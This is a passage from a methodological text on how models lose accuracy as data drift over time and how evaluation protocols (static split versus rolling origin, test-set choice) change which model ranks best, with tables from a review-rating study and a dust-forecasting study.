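The error is largest for models that improve most with more training data. CNN-L's starting accuracy rose from 50% when trained on 1905 alone to 97% when trained through 1944, while MLP-S's rose from 40% to 66%. This may help explain why convolutional networks lost more accuracy than pretrained encoders on average but less when training stopped in 1944. It doesn't explain the whole difference between CNN-L and MLP-S, since CNN-L also lost more when training stopped in 1944 (16.8 points against 7.9). Calculating the fall separately for each training date, then averaging, would avoid the error.

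The study also tested models that predict star ratings from the text of product reviews. It compared a simple network that ignores word order with recurrent networks, which read the words in sequence. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better), with equal weight for each star rating.

| Trained on reviews up to | Simple: start | Simple: later | Recurrent: start | Recurrent: later |
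|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Mid-2017 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mid-2020 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The first row matches what Hand would predict, as the more complex networks start ahead and later fall behind. In the other two rows, their performance drops more than the simple network's, but they stay ahead. The mid-2014 models were trained on only half a year of reviews and tested over the longest period, so either factor could explain the reversal.

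A model that is robust on one task may not be on another. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, had the smallest increase in error of any model on the reviews. On a third task, sorting scientific abstracts by subject, it had the second-largest loss of 20 models. Most of the others lost between 2.5 and 3.7 points there, so the choice of network hardly mattered. According to the study, the families were not matched for size, and on the portraits the smallest networks of several families lost less than the larger ones. Size may therefore account for some of the differences between families.

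### Measuring how far the protocol moves the ranking

Even with a fixed measure, the way the evaluator trains and tests the models can decide which one wins. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) measured how often this happens. Their three models forecast the daily concentration of fine dust in the air, which is a quantity rather than a class. One repeats the last value, one is a standard statistical model of seasonal series, and one is a set of boosted decision trees.

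The study compares two protocols at 425 European measuring stations. The models train only once under a static split, but retrain every month under a rolling origin. Both protocols score forecasts made one to seven days ahead, for the same days in the last two years of data.

Monahan and da Silva also made small changes within each protocol to test whether the protocols disagree with each other more than slightly different versions of the same protocol do. They moved the end of the static training window by one or three months and the monthly retraining dates by 15 days. After each change, they retrained every model and scored the same forecasts. They measured disagreement by Kendall's rank correlation, which converts to the share of pairs of models that swap places. The winner at a station counts as changed if the best model differs for at least four of the seven forecast lengths.

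| What changes | Pairs that swap, 3 models | Winner changes, 3 models | Pairs that swap, 9 models | Winner changes, 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static split to rolling origin | 40% | 35.3% | 27% | 60.2% |
| Retraining dates, by 15 days | 12% | 4.9% | 13% | 22.8% |
| End of static training, by 1 or 3 months | 4% | 0.8% | 8% | 27.2% |

Two unrelated rankings would differ on half the pairs, so 40% is a large disagreement. The winner changed at 31.5% of the 365 stations in the United States with three models and at 67.4% with nine. Adding models made the choice of winner less stable, although a smaller share of pairs swapped. The weakest models stayed at the bottom, and the changes were among several good ones at the top. With nine models, moving the training window by a few months changed the winner at more than a quarter of the European stations.

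Repeating each protocol with slightly different dates did not remove the disagreement. When Monahan and da Silva combined the rankings from 13 static runs, the winner still differed from the rolling-origin winner at 33% of European stations. The figure was 37% when they combined 15 rolling-origin runs.

The winner can change even when both protocols are reliable, because the static split tests frozen models and the rolling origin tests models that keep being retrained. The static models also trained on data that ended almost two years before the test. When the researchers let the training data run right up to the test, 39% of pairs still swapped, so this gap explains little. But the models in that version were still fixed for two years, so the check cannot separate the effect of retraining from other differences between the protocols.

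Many of the swaps also involve models that are nearly equal. A significance test found a clear difference in accuracy between models at only 83 of the 425 European stations. At those stations 31% of pairs swapped, compared with 42% at the rest. A swap between two equally good models matters little to someone choosing one, but the winner-change figures don't measure how much accuracy a wrong choice would lose.

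The experiment also shows why the test examples must stay the same when the protocol changes. In an early version, moving the retraining dates also changed which days the models forecast, and 36% of pairs swapped. When the days were identical, 12% did. Most of the apparent effect of the retraining dates therefore came from the change in test days. Similarly, the choice of test records caused the reversal when Youssef assembled the same network traffic in two orders.

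An experimenter with a stream generator can run the same kind of check on classifiers. For each simulated stream, the experimenter keeps the later test batches fixed, moves the end of the training window by a batch or two, retrains every classifier, and counts how often the most robust one changes. The experimenter should choose the measure of robustness before seeing the results, and publish the starting score, the later score and the retrained reference's score for every classifier on every stream, so that readers can calculate all four measures.
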